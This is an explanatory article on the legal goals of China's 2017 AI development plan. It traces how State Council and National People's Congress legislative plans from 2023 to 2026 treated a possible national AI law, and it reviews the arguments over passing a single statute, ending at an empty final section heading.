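# China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and its timetable for AI legislation

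## What the 2017 plan promised on AI law

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan is China's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The State Council, China's cabinet, dated it 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. It covers research, industry, public services, defence, education and law, and its best-known aim is for China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council set three steps toward that aim, ending in 2020, 2025 and 2030, each with a goal for law and ethics. The 2025 date has passed, and in November 2026 China still had no national statute devoted to AI. Whether the State Council missed its timetable depends on exactly what it promised and what counts as a law in China.

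At a State Council Information Office (2017) briefing on 21 July, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, traced the plan to July 2016, when Xu Kuangdi and a group of fellow academicians proposed a major national programme of AI research. The Communist Party leadership took up the idea quickly. The science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted the text with other bodies that Li did not name. Reflecting its origin among scientists, the plan is mostly about technologies, industries and talent. Law appears only in one short passage in each of the three steps and in a few paragraphs near the end.

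### The three legal goals

The table lists the plan's legal goals next to its industry targets for the same years. The wording of the legal goals comes from *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy.

| By | Legal goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "initially establishing AI ethical norms, policies, and regulations in some areas" | above 150 billion yuan | above 1 trillion yuan |
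| 2025 | "the initial establishment of AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policy systems", plus the capacity to assess and control AI security | above 400 billion yuan | above 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | "more comprehensive AI laws and regulations, and an ethical norms and policy system" | above 1 trillion yuan | above 10 trillion yuan |

The State Council's *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017) first promises AI laws for 2025, a detail that is easy to miss in English. The goal for 2020 is 政策法规, "policies and regulations". The word for laws, 法律, first appears in the 2025 goal, 法律法规, "laws and regulations". Ethics comes first in the list for 2020, and law comes first from 2025 on. The 2025 goal is also no longer limited to "some areas", so it promises laws for AI in general.

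How strictly to read 法律 ("laws") is arguable. In strict legal usage it means an act of the legislature and 法规 means lower-ranking regulations, and on that reading the 2025 goal required the legislature to enact something. But Chinese officials also use the pair as a stock phrase for legal rules of every kind. Chinese nouns have no plural either, so the phrase could mean one law, several laws, or AI clauses spread across many laws. The goal's last word, 体系 ("system"), suggests several. DigiChina's translators applied it only to policy in the 2025 goal, but it reads more naturally as covering the whole list, meaning a single system of laws and regulations, ethical norms and policies. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs, which published another English version as the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), kept the same ambiguity.

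初步建立, "initially establish", is even vaguer. The State Council set no measure for it, such as a number of acts, a list of subjects they had to cover or a minimum legal rank. The phrase is also stock planning language, and it appears in both the 2020 legal goal and the 2025 goal for AI theory and technology. The 2025 legal goal could be read as requiring only a handful of binding rules or as requiring an act of the legislature, and the wording doesn't settle which. The 2030 goal uses 更加完善, a comparative meaning more complete, or better developed, than what existed before. DigiChina translates it as "more comprehensive", which should not be taken to mean a comprehensive AI law, a single statute for the whole field.

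The plan does not mention such a statute. The characters 人工智能法, the natural short title for an AI law, occur in the Chinese text only as the first part of longer phrases such as "AI laws and regulations". The government's own English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), was less specific than the plan, stating that laws and regulations on AI "should be formulated" but giving no date. Some press coverage made the promise sound firmer than it was. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) reported that China "will establish laws and policies governing AI industries by 2025", omitting the plan's word "initial".

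The plan set numerical targets for industry but not for law, so the industry targets are much easier to check, although people can disagree about what belongs to the "core industry". Caixin Global compared the 2020 target with an estimate by the firm iiMedia Research, which put the core industry at 15.2 billion yuan in 2017, and concluded that the State Council wanted roughly a tenfold increase in three years.

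### What counts as a law

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the ranks of China's national legal acts, which matter for any verdict on the 2025 goal. *NPC 2023* (2023), by NPC Observer, a site that follows the legislature, describes the law as semi-constitutional because it determines who may make which rules and which rules prevail.

Laws rank directly below the constitution, and only the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, and its Standing Committee can pass them. The full Congress normally meets once a year and passes "basic laws" on crime, civil matters and state institutions. The Standing Committee, a smaller permanent body, passes the other laws, usually after discussing a bill at three meetings. One example is the latest revision of the Administrative Reconsideration Law, under which people can challenge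 official decisions. According to NPC Observer's *Administrative Reconsideration Law of the People’s Republic of China*, the Ministry of Justice was the principal drafter, the State Council submitted the bill, and the Standing Committee passed it in September 2023 after three rounds of discussion. An AI bill from the State Council would go through the same process.

Administrative regulations rank one step below laws. The State Council makes them and the premier signs them. In December 2025, Premier Li Qiang signed one on the supervision of administrative law enforcement, according to Xinhua's *China issues regulations on supervision over administrative law enforcement* (2025).

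Departmental rules rank lower still. Ministries and agencies issue them, alone or jointly, and their heads sign them. One example is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other departments issued in 2023.

Ministry rules have narrower legal authority than laws. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may not use a departmental rule to reduce people's rights or add to their obligations without a basis in a law or an act of the State Council. Under Article 11, only a law may govern some subjects, including crimes and their punishment and the basic civil system.

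The 2017 plan is not on this ladder. The State Council issued it as a notice, document No. 35 of 2017, instructing provincial governments and its own ministries and agencies to carry it out. *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2020), an entry in China Justice Observer's legal database, classes it as "Government policy". Such a notice is an order to the State Council's subordinates, and the legislature is not one of them. Under the National People's Congress' *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018), the Congress is the highest organ of state power, and its Standing Committee oversees the State Council and can revoke any State Council regulation, decision or order that conflicts with a law. The State Council can draft and submit an AI bill, but the Council of Chairpersons, which runs the Standing Committee's daily business, decides whether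 and when the bill goes on the agenda.

So if the 2025 goal did include a statute, the State Council was promising something it legally could not deliver alone. But the plan very likely still carried political weight with the legislature, because the Communist Party leads legislation under Article 3 of the Legislation Law, and the State Council drew up the plan at the request of the Party's Central Committee.

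### The legal tasks

The State Council turned the goals into tasks in Part V, on "guarantee measures". The first is to develop laws, regulations and ethical norms "that promote the development of AI", which suggests that promoting AI was a main purpose of the law. None of the tasks has its own deadline, and some are worded more firmly than others.

The State Council ordered only research on the hardest questions, which were who bears civil and criminal responsibility when an AI application does harm, how to protect privacy and property rights, and how to use information securely. Rules on criminal responsibility and changes to the basic civil system would need an act of the legislature, so the plan committed least to the work that most depended on new laws.

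The plan's wording is firmer on traceability and accountability. It calls for a system to trace a harmful result to its source and hold a person or company to account. The same sentence calls for clarifying the 法律主体 of AI and the related rights, obligations and responsibilities. DigiChina translated the term as "main body", but it means "legal subject", an entity that can hold rights and owe duties in law. The sentence does not specify whether that is the developer, the operator, the user or, conceivably, the AI system itself.

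The State Council wanted safety regulations for autonomous driving and service robots first, and quickly, to lay a legal foundation for the rapid use of the technology. An incident that July showed the need for them. Robin Li, the head of the internet company Baidu, rode through Beijing in a self-driving prototype, and Caixin Global reported that the police were investigating the trip as an apparent breach of highway law. *科技部副部长解读我国首个人工智能发展规划*, by Chen, Yu and Hu, is an interview with Wang Zhigang, then vice-minister and Party secretary at the science ministry, published for the state news agency Xinhua on 21 July 2017. In it, Wang promised faster work on safety 条例, a common title for administrative regulations, for the two fields. The most concrete legal promise of 2017 therefore seems to have been for legislation of the State Council's own rank, one below a statute. Wang left out the legal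 goals when he summed up the plan's three steps in the same interview.

A separate item in Part V, on supervision, adds some detail to the 2025 goal of being able to assess and control AI security. The State Council described a two-tier structure of accountability for design and oversight of use. Together the tiers were to cover the whole process, from algorithm design through product development to application. Regulators were to punish data abuse, privacy violations and ethical breaches more heavily. The State Council also planned early-warning mechanisms, systematic test methods, security certification and a cross-field testing platform. The authorities were to watch AI's effect on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the longer term.

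Agencies can do much of this without a statute. They can build test platforms and certification schemes under existing powers, and write departmental rules wherever a law already gives them grounds. If Part V defines the legal goals, the result is likely to be a collection of instruments of different legal rank, and ministries may well produce most of them.

### Who was to carry it out

Part VI put a leading group in charge, a high-level coordinating body for reform of the science and technology system. Its duties included pushing forward AI-related laws and regulations and supervising the departments that did the work. Day-to-day implementation fell to a new office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology. The State Council also called for an advisory committee on AI strategy, and this came quickly: the ministry announced it on 15 November 2017, with 27 members, most of them academics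 and researchers and five from industry, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.)

The departments were to split the plan into tasks, name a unit responsible for each, and write schedules and implementation plans by year and by phase. The industry ministry produced one such follow-up, a three-year action plan for AI industries up to 2020, which appeared in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The State Council prescribed annual assessments and a mid-term evaluation. It also allowed for "dynamic adjustment" based on progress on tasks, the completion of interim goals and new trends in the technology, so the dates are less firm than they look. The plan does not require the assessments to be published and sets no consequence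 for missing a goal. The media were to publicise new progress and achievements promptly.

The State Council had told the leading group to push AI legislation forward, but a reorganisation of Party and state bodies abolished the group in March 2023, with a little under three years left on the 2025 goal. The reorganisation, set out in CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), also created a Central Science and Technology Commission under the Party's Central Committee to deliberate on national strategies, plans and policies in the field. The restructured science ministry became the commission's executive body.

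## The State Council's legislative plans, 2023 to 2026

The State Council first listed a draft AI law in its annual legislative plan in June 2023, three months after the reorganisation that abolished the leading group and two and a half years before the end of 2025. The 2024 plan also listed a draft AI law, but the 2025 and 2026 plans did not, even though the State Council was by then asking for faster work on AI legislation.

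Each plan has a main text, which sets priorities, and an annex, which lists projects. The annex first lists numbered bills that the State Council intends to submit (拟提请) to the NPC Standing Committee and names the ministry drafting each one. An unnumbered paragraph then lists the preparatory projects, which are bills the State Council is preparing to submit (预备提请), and gives no drafter or date for them. According to the 2025 plan (State Council General Office, 2025), before a bill is submitted, the drafting ministry consults the other ministries affected and sends its text to the Ministry of Justice, which reviews it, tries to settle disagreements and can return a draft that isn't ready.

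| Plan | Released | Wording on an AI law | Place in the plan | Bills for submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 June 2023 | "draft AI law" | annex, preparatory project | 17 |
| 2024 | 9 May 2024 | "draft AI law" | annex, preparatory project | 21 |
| 2025 | 14 May 2025 | "advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI" | main text only | 16 |
| 2026 | 11 May 2026 | "accelerate comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of AI" | main text only | 14 |

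### A bill in preparation

In its 2023 annex, the State Council listed 17 bills for submission and another 34 as in preparation. The draft AI law (人工智能法草案) was one of the 34, listed between a radio and television law and a law on pharmacists.

Some of the press took this as a promise of quick action. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that the draft would go to the Standing Committee that year. Feng's *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* (2023) also expected a draft to be ready for lawmakers within the year, and counted it among "more than 50 measures up for review". That figure probably combines the 17 and the 34, which would ignore the difference between the two tiers. An English summary by the State Council (2023) counted only the 17 as proposed for deliberation. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda*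 (2023) was more careful, reporting that the State Council had included "preparing" a draft and that the timeline was unclear.

At least some people in China saw the bill in 2023 as part of carrying out the 2017 plan. Li Zonghui, vice president of an AI law institute at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, told the Global Times that an AI law was part of a national design dating back to 2017, and the article then cited the plan's goal of an initial system of AI laws.

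A bill's place in the preparatory tier is a weak guide to when it will be submitted. Ten of the 34 bills in that tier in 2023, two of them under changed names, were listed for submission in 2025, but the telecommunications, consumption tax and railway bills were still in preparation in 2026. Even a place in the upper tier does not guarantee submission that year. The State Council listed a social assistance bill for submission in 2023 and again in 2025.

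The AI bill's status did not change in 2024. Wininger (2024), in *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan*, reported that the draft was among those "prepared to be submitted", separate from the 21 bills for submission. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, likewise described it as a preparatory project for the second year running. The State Council's official English summary, *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024), does not mention AI. Akin Gump, a law firm, repeated the misreading of 2023 in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), writing that the State Council would submit the draft in 2024.

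### Off the lists in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 plan mattered most for the timetable because it covered the last year for meeting the 2025 goal. Its main text contains one sentence on AI legislation, 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作, "advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI". The sentence comes at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, after a list of projects that includes regulations on protecting traditional villages. The annex lists no AI law among the 16 bills for submission or the 25 in preparation. The State Council's own projects include no AI regulation either.

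*Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025), a comment by the policy consultancy Trivium China, observed that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". This understates the change, because the bill had lost its place in the annex. The plan gives no reason. Work on the law may still have continued. The General Office marked the published text as abridged and told ministries to keep studying projects that were under research but not in the plan. The annex also allows for unnamed projects assigned by the Party leadership and the State Council.

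Two other projects help in interpreting the change. The pharmacist law, listed next to the AI law in 2023, was also missing in 2025 but returned as a preparatory project in 2026, so a bill can drop out and come back. In 2025 the State Council treated legislation on outward investment almost as it treated AI legislation, with only an instruction in the main text to "advance" it and no entry in the annex. A year later it was on the list of administrative regulations, with three drafting bodies named. "Legislation" (立法) in these plans can therefore result in an act of the State Council, which ranks one level below a law. When the State Council replaced "draft AI law" with "legislative work", it stopped committing itself on paper to a statute.

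The 2026 plan has stronger wording. The State Council called for improving AI governance and for 加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法, accelerating comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI. It also called for faster work on rules for important applications and for what it called the common elements of AI, such as data, computing power, algorithms, property rights and the security of networks and supply chains. The words "accelerate" and "comprehensive" were new since 2025. But China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), a translation of the annex, lists no AI law among the 14 bills for submission or the 28 in preparation, and no general AI regulation among the State Council's own projects.

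The State Council moved seven of the 25 bills in preparation in 2025 up to the 2026 list for submission, including revisions of the laws on teachers, lawyers and customs. The AI law could not have been one of them because it had left the preparation tier the year before. Formally, it was further from submission in 2026 than in 2023, although the language about it had become more urgent. The annex is probably a better guide than that language to what the State Council expected to finish soon, because it names the bills and, for those nearest submission, the ministries that have to produce a text.

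### What officials promised in 2026

On 12 March, after the annual session of the legislature, the minister of justice, He Rong, promised faster *research* on legislation for AI and for the low-altitude economy, meaning drones and other low-flying aircraft, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). She made a firmer commitment on airspace management, promising to introduce rules that year. Even so, two months later the State Council listed those rules only as a preparatory project, below the upper tier of its plan.

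On 27 May the vice-minister Wu Zeng told a State Council Information Office briefing that the government would "speed up research on and advance" comprehensive AI legislation. The State Council had dropped the word "research" from its plan just over two weeks earlier. Wu said more plainly that the government would make a regulation on the unified national market, his first item for 2026.

The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, went further on 31 July, when its spokesman Jiang Yi said it would speed up the legislative process for the AI law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). Jiang used the term 人工智能法, the title that had disappeared from the annex. This is the best sign in 2026 that the officials involved still had a statute in mind, not only a State Council regulation.

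Officials made more promises that autumn, but no AI bill appeared. On 16 September, another vice-minister of justice, Li Mingzheng, said the ministry had finished reviewing 37 legislative projects that year, according to Qi's Xinhua report, *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目* (2026). Li's examples included bills on finance and road traffic safety that had reached the Standing Committee, but nothing on AI. At a Beijing symposium on international commercial law, Yang Xiangbin of the same ministry argued for advancing AI-related legislation, according to *司法部杨向斌* (Beijing News, 2 November 2026).

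Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the planning agency's department for innovation and high technology, gave the fullest statement a day later. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that Wang promised to sum up China's experience in governing AI and to speed up "foundational and comprehensive" legislation. The legislation would build the "four beams and eight pillars" (an idiom for a building's main supports) of a system of AI laws and regulations. Wang also promised quicker rules on data, computing power, algorithms and key applications, plus safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life of an AI system. The wording of "system of AI laws and regulations" is close to that of the 2025 goal, and Wang described the system's main supports as still to be built.

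None of these officials gave a date for publishing a draft, submitting it to the legislature or voting on it. Their wording became firmer between March, when they spoke of research, and July, when they spoke of the legislative process. They may well have known of non-public drafting. But after four years of plans, the State Council had not publicly named a ministry to draft the law.

### Law in the wider plans

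In 2017 the State Council set the same three dates for its goals on AI law and AI adoption. Its "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, a policy for spreading AI through the economy and public services, set dates only for adoption, with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The opinions also call for improving AI laws, regulations and ethical guidelines and for advancing legislation on the healthy development of AI, but give no deadline. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, similarly call for better AI laws and regulations, together with policies, application standards and ethical guidelines.

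On 23 October 2026 the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body, issued a more specific national plan for the same five years, covering informatisation, the spread of digital technology through government and the economy. According to Beijing News' *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* (2026), the commission wants to advance "foundational" legislation on AI, the digital economy, telecommunications, cybercrime and online violence. The telecommunications bill has already been in preparation for a long time. The commission also wants judicial interpretations on AI, in which the highest judicial bodies explain how to apply existing law. On driverless vehicles it asks only for stronger legislative research, nine years after the State Council made safety rules for autonomous driving a priority.

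### Reasons for waiting

In a July 2024 speech, Wang Hongyu gave the most detailed official case for caution. Wang headed the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, which does legal work for the NPC Standing Committee, and so spoke for the legislature's staff rather than the State Council. Geopolitechs, which reported the speech, considered it the clearest account yet of lawmakers' thinking on AI.

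Wang's main worry was that early regulation would harm industry. Wang acknowledged that AI carries risks in its early stages, but argued that exaggerating them could slow the technology and lose China its competitive position, and that "not developing" was itself the greatest insecurity. As an example of the harm early regulation can do, Wang cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of a motorised road vehicle. Wang therefore preferred a step-by-step approach. Courts and lawmakers should first interpret existing rules broadly, for example on whether developers may train models on copyrighted work. Local governments or the State Council could regulate particular uses, as they had with connected vehicles. Where industry had an urgent problem, lawmakers could pass "small, fast, and nimble" acts or amendments. A general AI law should then cover only basic questions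 common to the whole field.

The worry about burdens is a better argument against a strict law than against any law at all. In Chen Lei's interview for Legal Daily, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), Dai Xin, a deputy dean of Peking University's law school, favors a law that sets safety limits but leaves companies some room for trial and error. Dai also wants it to show them clear ways to comply when they handle data, build models and deploy them. A company might find one such law easier to follow than a growing number of separate rules, but this depends on what the law contains, and the government has published no text.

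Another reason to wait is that AI is changing quickly, so lawmakers may fix rules for systems that soon change. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, told Legal Daily that the right time for a national AI law depends on understanding how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how existing rules and supervision work in practice. These conditions are sensible but hard to test. Zhi set no measure for any of them, and AI changes so fast that someone could say every year that the first had not been met. In 2023 Zhu Tingshao, who studies AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Psychology, had cited AI's unprecedented speed of development as a reason to have a law. Zhu told the Global Times that criminals could exploit AI and that an up-to-date law would keep the industry on a healthy path. Li Zonghui argued that a law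 was urgent because AI was already widely used, and this use was harming individual rights and endangering public safety.

Zhi also argues that AI carries different risks in different industries, and that a law that tries to cover everything may end up as a set of empty principles. Narrow rules can fit each problem, and court cases and local experiments can supply experience for a later national law. Dai's answer is that the law should concentrate on a framework, naming the values and interests that everyone in the industry must attend to and settling who decides which questions and by what procedure. Lawmakers can write such rules without predicting the technology, and can leave technical detail to ministries. The law would still be fairly abstract, so Dai's proposal meets only part of Zhi's objection.

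### The case for one statute

Supporters of a single AI law often argue that it would make the rules consistent. Hu Ming and Hong Tao of Zhejiang University argued in *我国人工智能立法的模式选择与制度展开* (2024) that once the AI law was in the 2023 plan, the debate should move from whether to legislate to how. They compared a unified model, with one law at the top, and a dispersed model, with many separate rules. They proposed combining the two, with a basic AI law as the main body and branch laws on promoting the industry and on technical standards, so that risk rules, support for industry and standards would fit together. A preference for narrow rules is compatible with this design if the narrow rules come first and the basic law later ties them together, in which case the practical disagreement is mostly about timing.

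The arguments about rank and liability come partly from Zhi, who does not oppose an eventual law. For the next three to five years, Zhi recommends raising the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment to a higher legal rank, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an English version of the interview, gives their current rank as "administrative regulations", but Zhi's word was 规章, which here means departmental rules. The rules could therefore be raised either to a law or by one rank to an administrative regulation, which the State Council can issue without a vote in the legislature.

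Zhi also wants clear lines of responsibility between AI developers, providers and users, and better remedies for people AI harms. This is perhaps the strongest reason for involving the legislature, since only a law can change the basic civil system, but it supports a law on liability more directly than a single law covering all of AI. The legislature could amend the Civil Code or another existing statute, the kind of step-by-step work Wang Hongyu had recommended.

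Scholars have written several draft AI laws, so a lack of texts does not explain the delay. In August 2023, two months after the bill first appeared in a State Council plan, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had completed a model law, which DigiChina published in an English translation organised by the consultancy Concordia AI. Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024) reports that seven law schools issued a rival draft on 16 March 2024, and attributes the uncertain timetable to the complexity of the legal issues. A month later, a group of institutes and universities published version 2.0 of the model law. To address fears of overburdening companies, it would require licences only for activities on a "negative list" and simple registration for the rest. By mid-October 2026 Zhejiang University had also proposed an AI law, which Caixin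 covered. These drafts have no official standing, and scholars do not have to reconcile the interests of competing ministries, as the State Council does. In its 2025 plan, the State Council told the Ministry of Justice to take serious disagreements over bills to a higher level so that they would not drag on.

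## The legislature's plans, 2023 to 2026

The NPC Standing Committee keeps its own lists of bills. Between 2023 and 2026, it listed AI only as a subject for possible legislation, never as a named law. Its entry on AI hardly changed from 2024 to 2026, unlike the State Council's wording.

### How the Standing Committee ranks bills

Since 1993, each Standing Committee has adopted a five-year legislative plan for its term, which the Party's central leadership must approve. The current plan was released on 7 September 2023 and lists 130 projects, according to a full translation by NPC Observer (2023). Category I has 79 bills that the Standing Committee considers fairly ripe and intends to review before its term ends in 2028. Category II has 51 bills that drafters should work on without delay and submit when conditions are ripe. Category III has about a dozen subjects, such as data ownership, that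 need more study to determine which laws would be necessary or feasible.

The plan isn't binding. Zhao Leji, who chairs the Standing Committee, called it the basis for the term's work but also "aspirational and guiding in nature". A bill's category still makes a large difference to its chances of being reviewed. NPC Observer calculated that the previous two Congresses reviewed about 75% of their Category I projects and 25% of those in Category II, though they did not pass every project they reviewed.

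The annual plans also have three tiers: bills under continued review, bills for first review, and preparatory projects. The Council of Chairpersons approves each plan in principle in December and revises it in April. For preparatory projects, the Standing Committee tells "the relevant parties" to press ahead with research and drafting, and it schedules a review only if circumstances allow.

### Where AI appears

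None of the 130 projects in the five-year plan is an AI law. The plan mentions AI only in a clause after the Category I list. This clause lets the Standing Committee take up unlisted bills that carry out Party decisions, and it covers several aims, including military development and "the healthy development of artificial intelligence". It allows the legislature to make, amend, repeal or interpret laws, or to adopt a decision, so the legislature could use it to amend an existing law or to pass a new one.

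NPC Observer interprets the clause as giving AI legislation the same priority as a Category I project, without committing the legislature to consider an AI law. This moved AI up from Category III, where the previous five-year plan had placed it. The Standing Committee moved five subjects up from that category in 2023, and AI was the only one that did not become a bill with a title. It also has no designated drafter, whereas each of the 130 named projects has a body responsible for drafting or submitting it. The clause can still produce laws, as a similar one in the previous plan led to a fair number of bills on defence and national security.

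The annual plans of the Standing Committee and the State Council differed on AI in 2023. The Standing Committee released its plan on 29 May, with 35 bills for review and 25 preparatory projects. NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) lists ten new laws among the preparatory projects, including laws on telecommunications and farmland protection but not AI. The State Council published its plan on 6 June and included a draft AI law.

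AI first appeared in the legislature's annual plans a year later, in the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (2024). The preparatory tier of that plan ends with "legislative projects" on the fiscal and tax system, internet governance and 人工智能健康发展, the healthy development of AI. The 2025 plan and the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) repeat the phrase on AI word for word, but the item on internet governance changed to unlawful conduct online in 2025 and online violence in 2026.

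AI ranks low even within the lowest tier. In each of the three years, the Standing Committee listed 22 preparatory bills by title and then added a few subjects without titles, including AI. It had not publicly decided whether to pass one law, several laws or a set of amendments. The annual plans also have their own clause for unlisted bills that carry out Party decisions, but none of the three mentions AI there, so the priority AI received in the five-year plan did not carry over into the yearly schedule.

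### Does a low listing mean a long wait?

Three other bills give some idea of how much a place on these lists is worth.

| Subject | Five-year plan | 2024 plan | 2025 plan | 2026 plan | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | clause after Category I | preparatory, no title | preparatory, no title | preparatory, no title | no bill |
| Antarctic activities law | absent | absent | preparatory | continued review | adopted 6 November |
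| Farmland protection law | Category I | preparatory | first review | continued review | third reading in August |
| Telecommunications law | Category II | preparatory | preparatory | preparatory | still preparatory |

The Antarctic law started behind AI legislation, because the Standing Committee left it out of both the five-year plan and the 2024 plan. The 2025 plan listed it as preparatory, and it became law less than 19 months after the Council of Chairpersons finalised that plan. The telecommunications law had a title and a place in Category II, and the State Council was responsible for it, but it stayed in the preparatory tier from 2023 to 2026.

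These examples may not be typical of preparatory bills. Of the 22 bills that the Standing Committee named as preparatory in 2024, 12 were on its lists for review in 2025 and another three in 2026. The other seven were still preparatory in 2026. Of the 22 named in 2025, 11 moved up to review in 2026. A preparatory bill thus has roughly an even chance of moving up each year, so the listing is a weak sign of delay. Bills can also move back down, as the revision of the State Compensation Law did in 2026 after moving up in 2025.

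Subjects listed without a title may be less likely to advance, although there are too few to draw a firm conclusion. In 2024 the Standing Committee called for research on a comprehensive law on finance, in the same sentence as its entry on AI. The 2025 plan listed this as the Finance Law, due for first review, and it was still awaiting that review in the 2026 plan. AI and the fiscal and tax system stayed on the list without titles in all three years.

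A finished draft probably matters more than the listing. The NPC's environment committee reported in October 2022 that it had completed a draft of the Antarctic law. *January 2024*, an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter (Changhao, 2024), reports that when deputies asked about the bill in 2023, the committee suggested that it still came under the five-year plan's aim to "improve the system of foreign-related laws". The clause containing that aim also mentions AI, and it was enough to keep a bill under consideration when a committee had a text and wanted to submit it. AI legislation had no publicly known text or sponsor, so the Antarctic law shows how quickly an AI bill could move after drafting but not how soon there will be one.

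### What deputies asked for and what the leadership promised

NPC deputies can ask for a law by submitting a motion, which needs the support of a whole delegation or at least 30 deputies. Changhao writes that the Congress has not acted directly on a motion in decades. It refers motions to its special committees, which consult the relevant ministries and other bodies and usually reply towards the end of the year. The replies sometimes reveal work that is not in the published plans.

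In 2023 Fang Lan and other deputies proposed an AI law to protect human rights, regulate AI ethics, establish a regulatory framework and promote international cooperation and standards. The education and science committee replied that State Council agencies were doing preliminary research, particularly on privacy and on liability for harm. The 2017 plan had set both research tasks six years earlier. The committee promised to urge the agencies to draft faster, so that an AI law could enter an annual plan "when the conditions are ripe". The Standing Committee's next annual plan listed AI as a subject but did not include an AI law.

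The committees' replies to the 2025 motions contained no meaningful update on the AI law, according to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*. Deputies submitted 226 motions in March 2026, the fewest in at least two decades by Changhao's (2026) count. The Standing Committee approved five committees' replies to these motions on 6 November, but the education and science committee was not among them, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the session.

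In its annual work reports, the Standing Committee also promised only research on AI legislation, not a bill. Cao (2025), in *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields*, reported that in March 2025 Zhao Leji announced plans to review 34 bills. On AI and other emerging fields, including the digital economy, big data and autonomous driving, lawmakers would only "intensify research on legislation". A year later Zhao (2026), in *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, listed the laws that the legislature would make or revise in 2026 and said it would also "strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors". AI was now the only sector he named, but the commitment was no firmer than in 2025.

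Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told the Global Times (2026) that month that AI legislation was a global problem and a new challenge for China, and that lawmakers had to balance regulating AI with safeguarding it. His remarks are closer to the cautious wording of the work reports than to the State Council's call two months later to "accelerate" comprehensive legislation. The two positions are compatible if the legislature was waiting for the State Council to send it a bill. The committee's 2023 reply suggests that it was, since the reply left the drafting to State Council agencies.

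### A treaty, not an AI law

In November 2026, on the day it adopted the Antarctic law, the Standing Committee also ratified an agreement on establishing a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as reported in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The agreement is a treaty and not a domestic statute, so the vote did not move an AI law up any of the lists. It also took a different route through the legislature. The Foreign Affairs Committee reported on the agreement to the Council of Chairpersons, while the Constitution and Law Committee reported on the draft laws, according to Xinhua's account of the Council's meeting on 4 November.

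### The time left before 2030

The 2017 plan's last legal goal, a "more comprehensive" system of AI laws and regulations, is due by 2030. As far as procedure goes, there is enough time to pass a statute by then. The Standing Committee held six sessions in 2025, according to Changhao's *Year in Review*. At that pace, the usual three readings would take about four months if held at consecutive sessions.

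Some bills move nearly that fast. The law against cross-border corruption was awaiting its first review when the Council of Chairpersons finalised the 2026 plan in April. The Standing Committee discussed the draft on 25 August, People's Daily reported, and adopted the law on 6 November. Other bills are delayed even after several readings. In *March 2025*, Changhao (2025) named five bills that had already had two reviews and would "most certainly pass in 2025". Four did, but the 2026 plan still listed the Financial Stability Law as under review.

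The current term ends in March 2028, which leaves time for about eight more sessions after November 2026. To pass an AI law in this term, the Standing Committee would need to hold the first reading by about October 2027, and the State Council would have to finish its consultations and review before then. The 2027 annual plan will be the next sign of whether this is likely. It should receive approval in principle in December 2026 and its final revision the following April. If that plan still lists AI as an untitled preparatory project, a law before March 2028 will be unlikely, though the clause for unlisted bills would still allow one.

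A bill that is partly through its readings in March 2028 would probably survive the change of term, since the new Standing Committee took over 17 projects from its predecessor in 2023. The next Standing Committee would have about 16 sessions between March 2028 and the end of 2030 if the pace stays the same.

If there is still no bill by then, the next five-year plan will matter more. It is likely to appear in the autumn of 2028, since the Standing Committee released its current plan six months into the term, and NPC Observer's archive dates the plan for the 2013 term to 30 October of that year. Listing an AI law by name in Category I would be a clear advance on the present clause. But Category I bills can be reviewed at any time during a term, and the next term runs to 2033, so a law might still not pass by 2030.

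The timetable would be tighter if the leadership treated the AI law as a "basic law", which the full Congress would have to pass at its annual session in March. No bill was before the legislature in November 2026, so the March 2027 session is almost certainly too early. That leaves three sessions, from 2028 to 2030.

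## The rules that existed when the 2025 date passed

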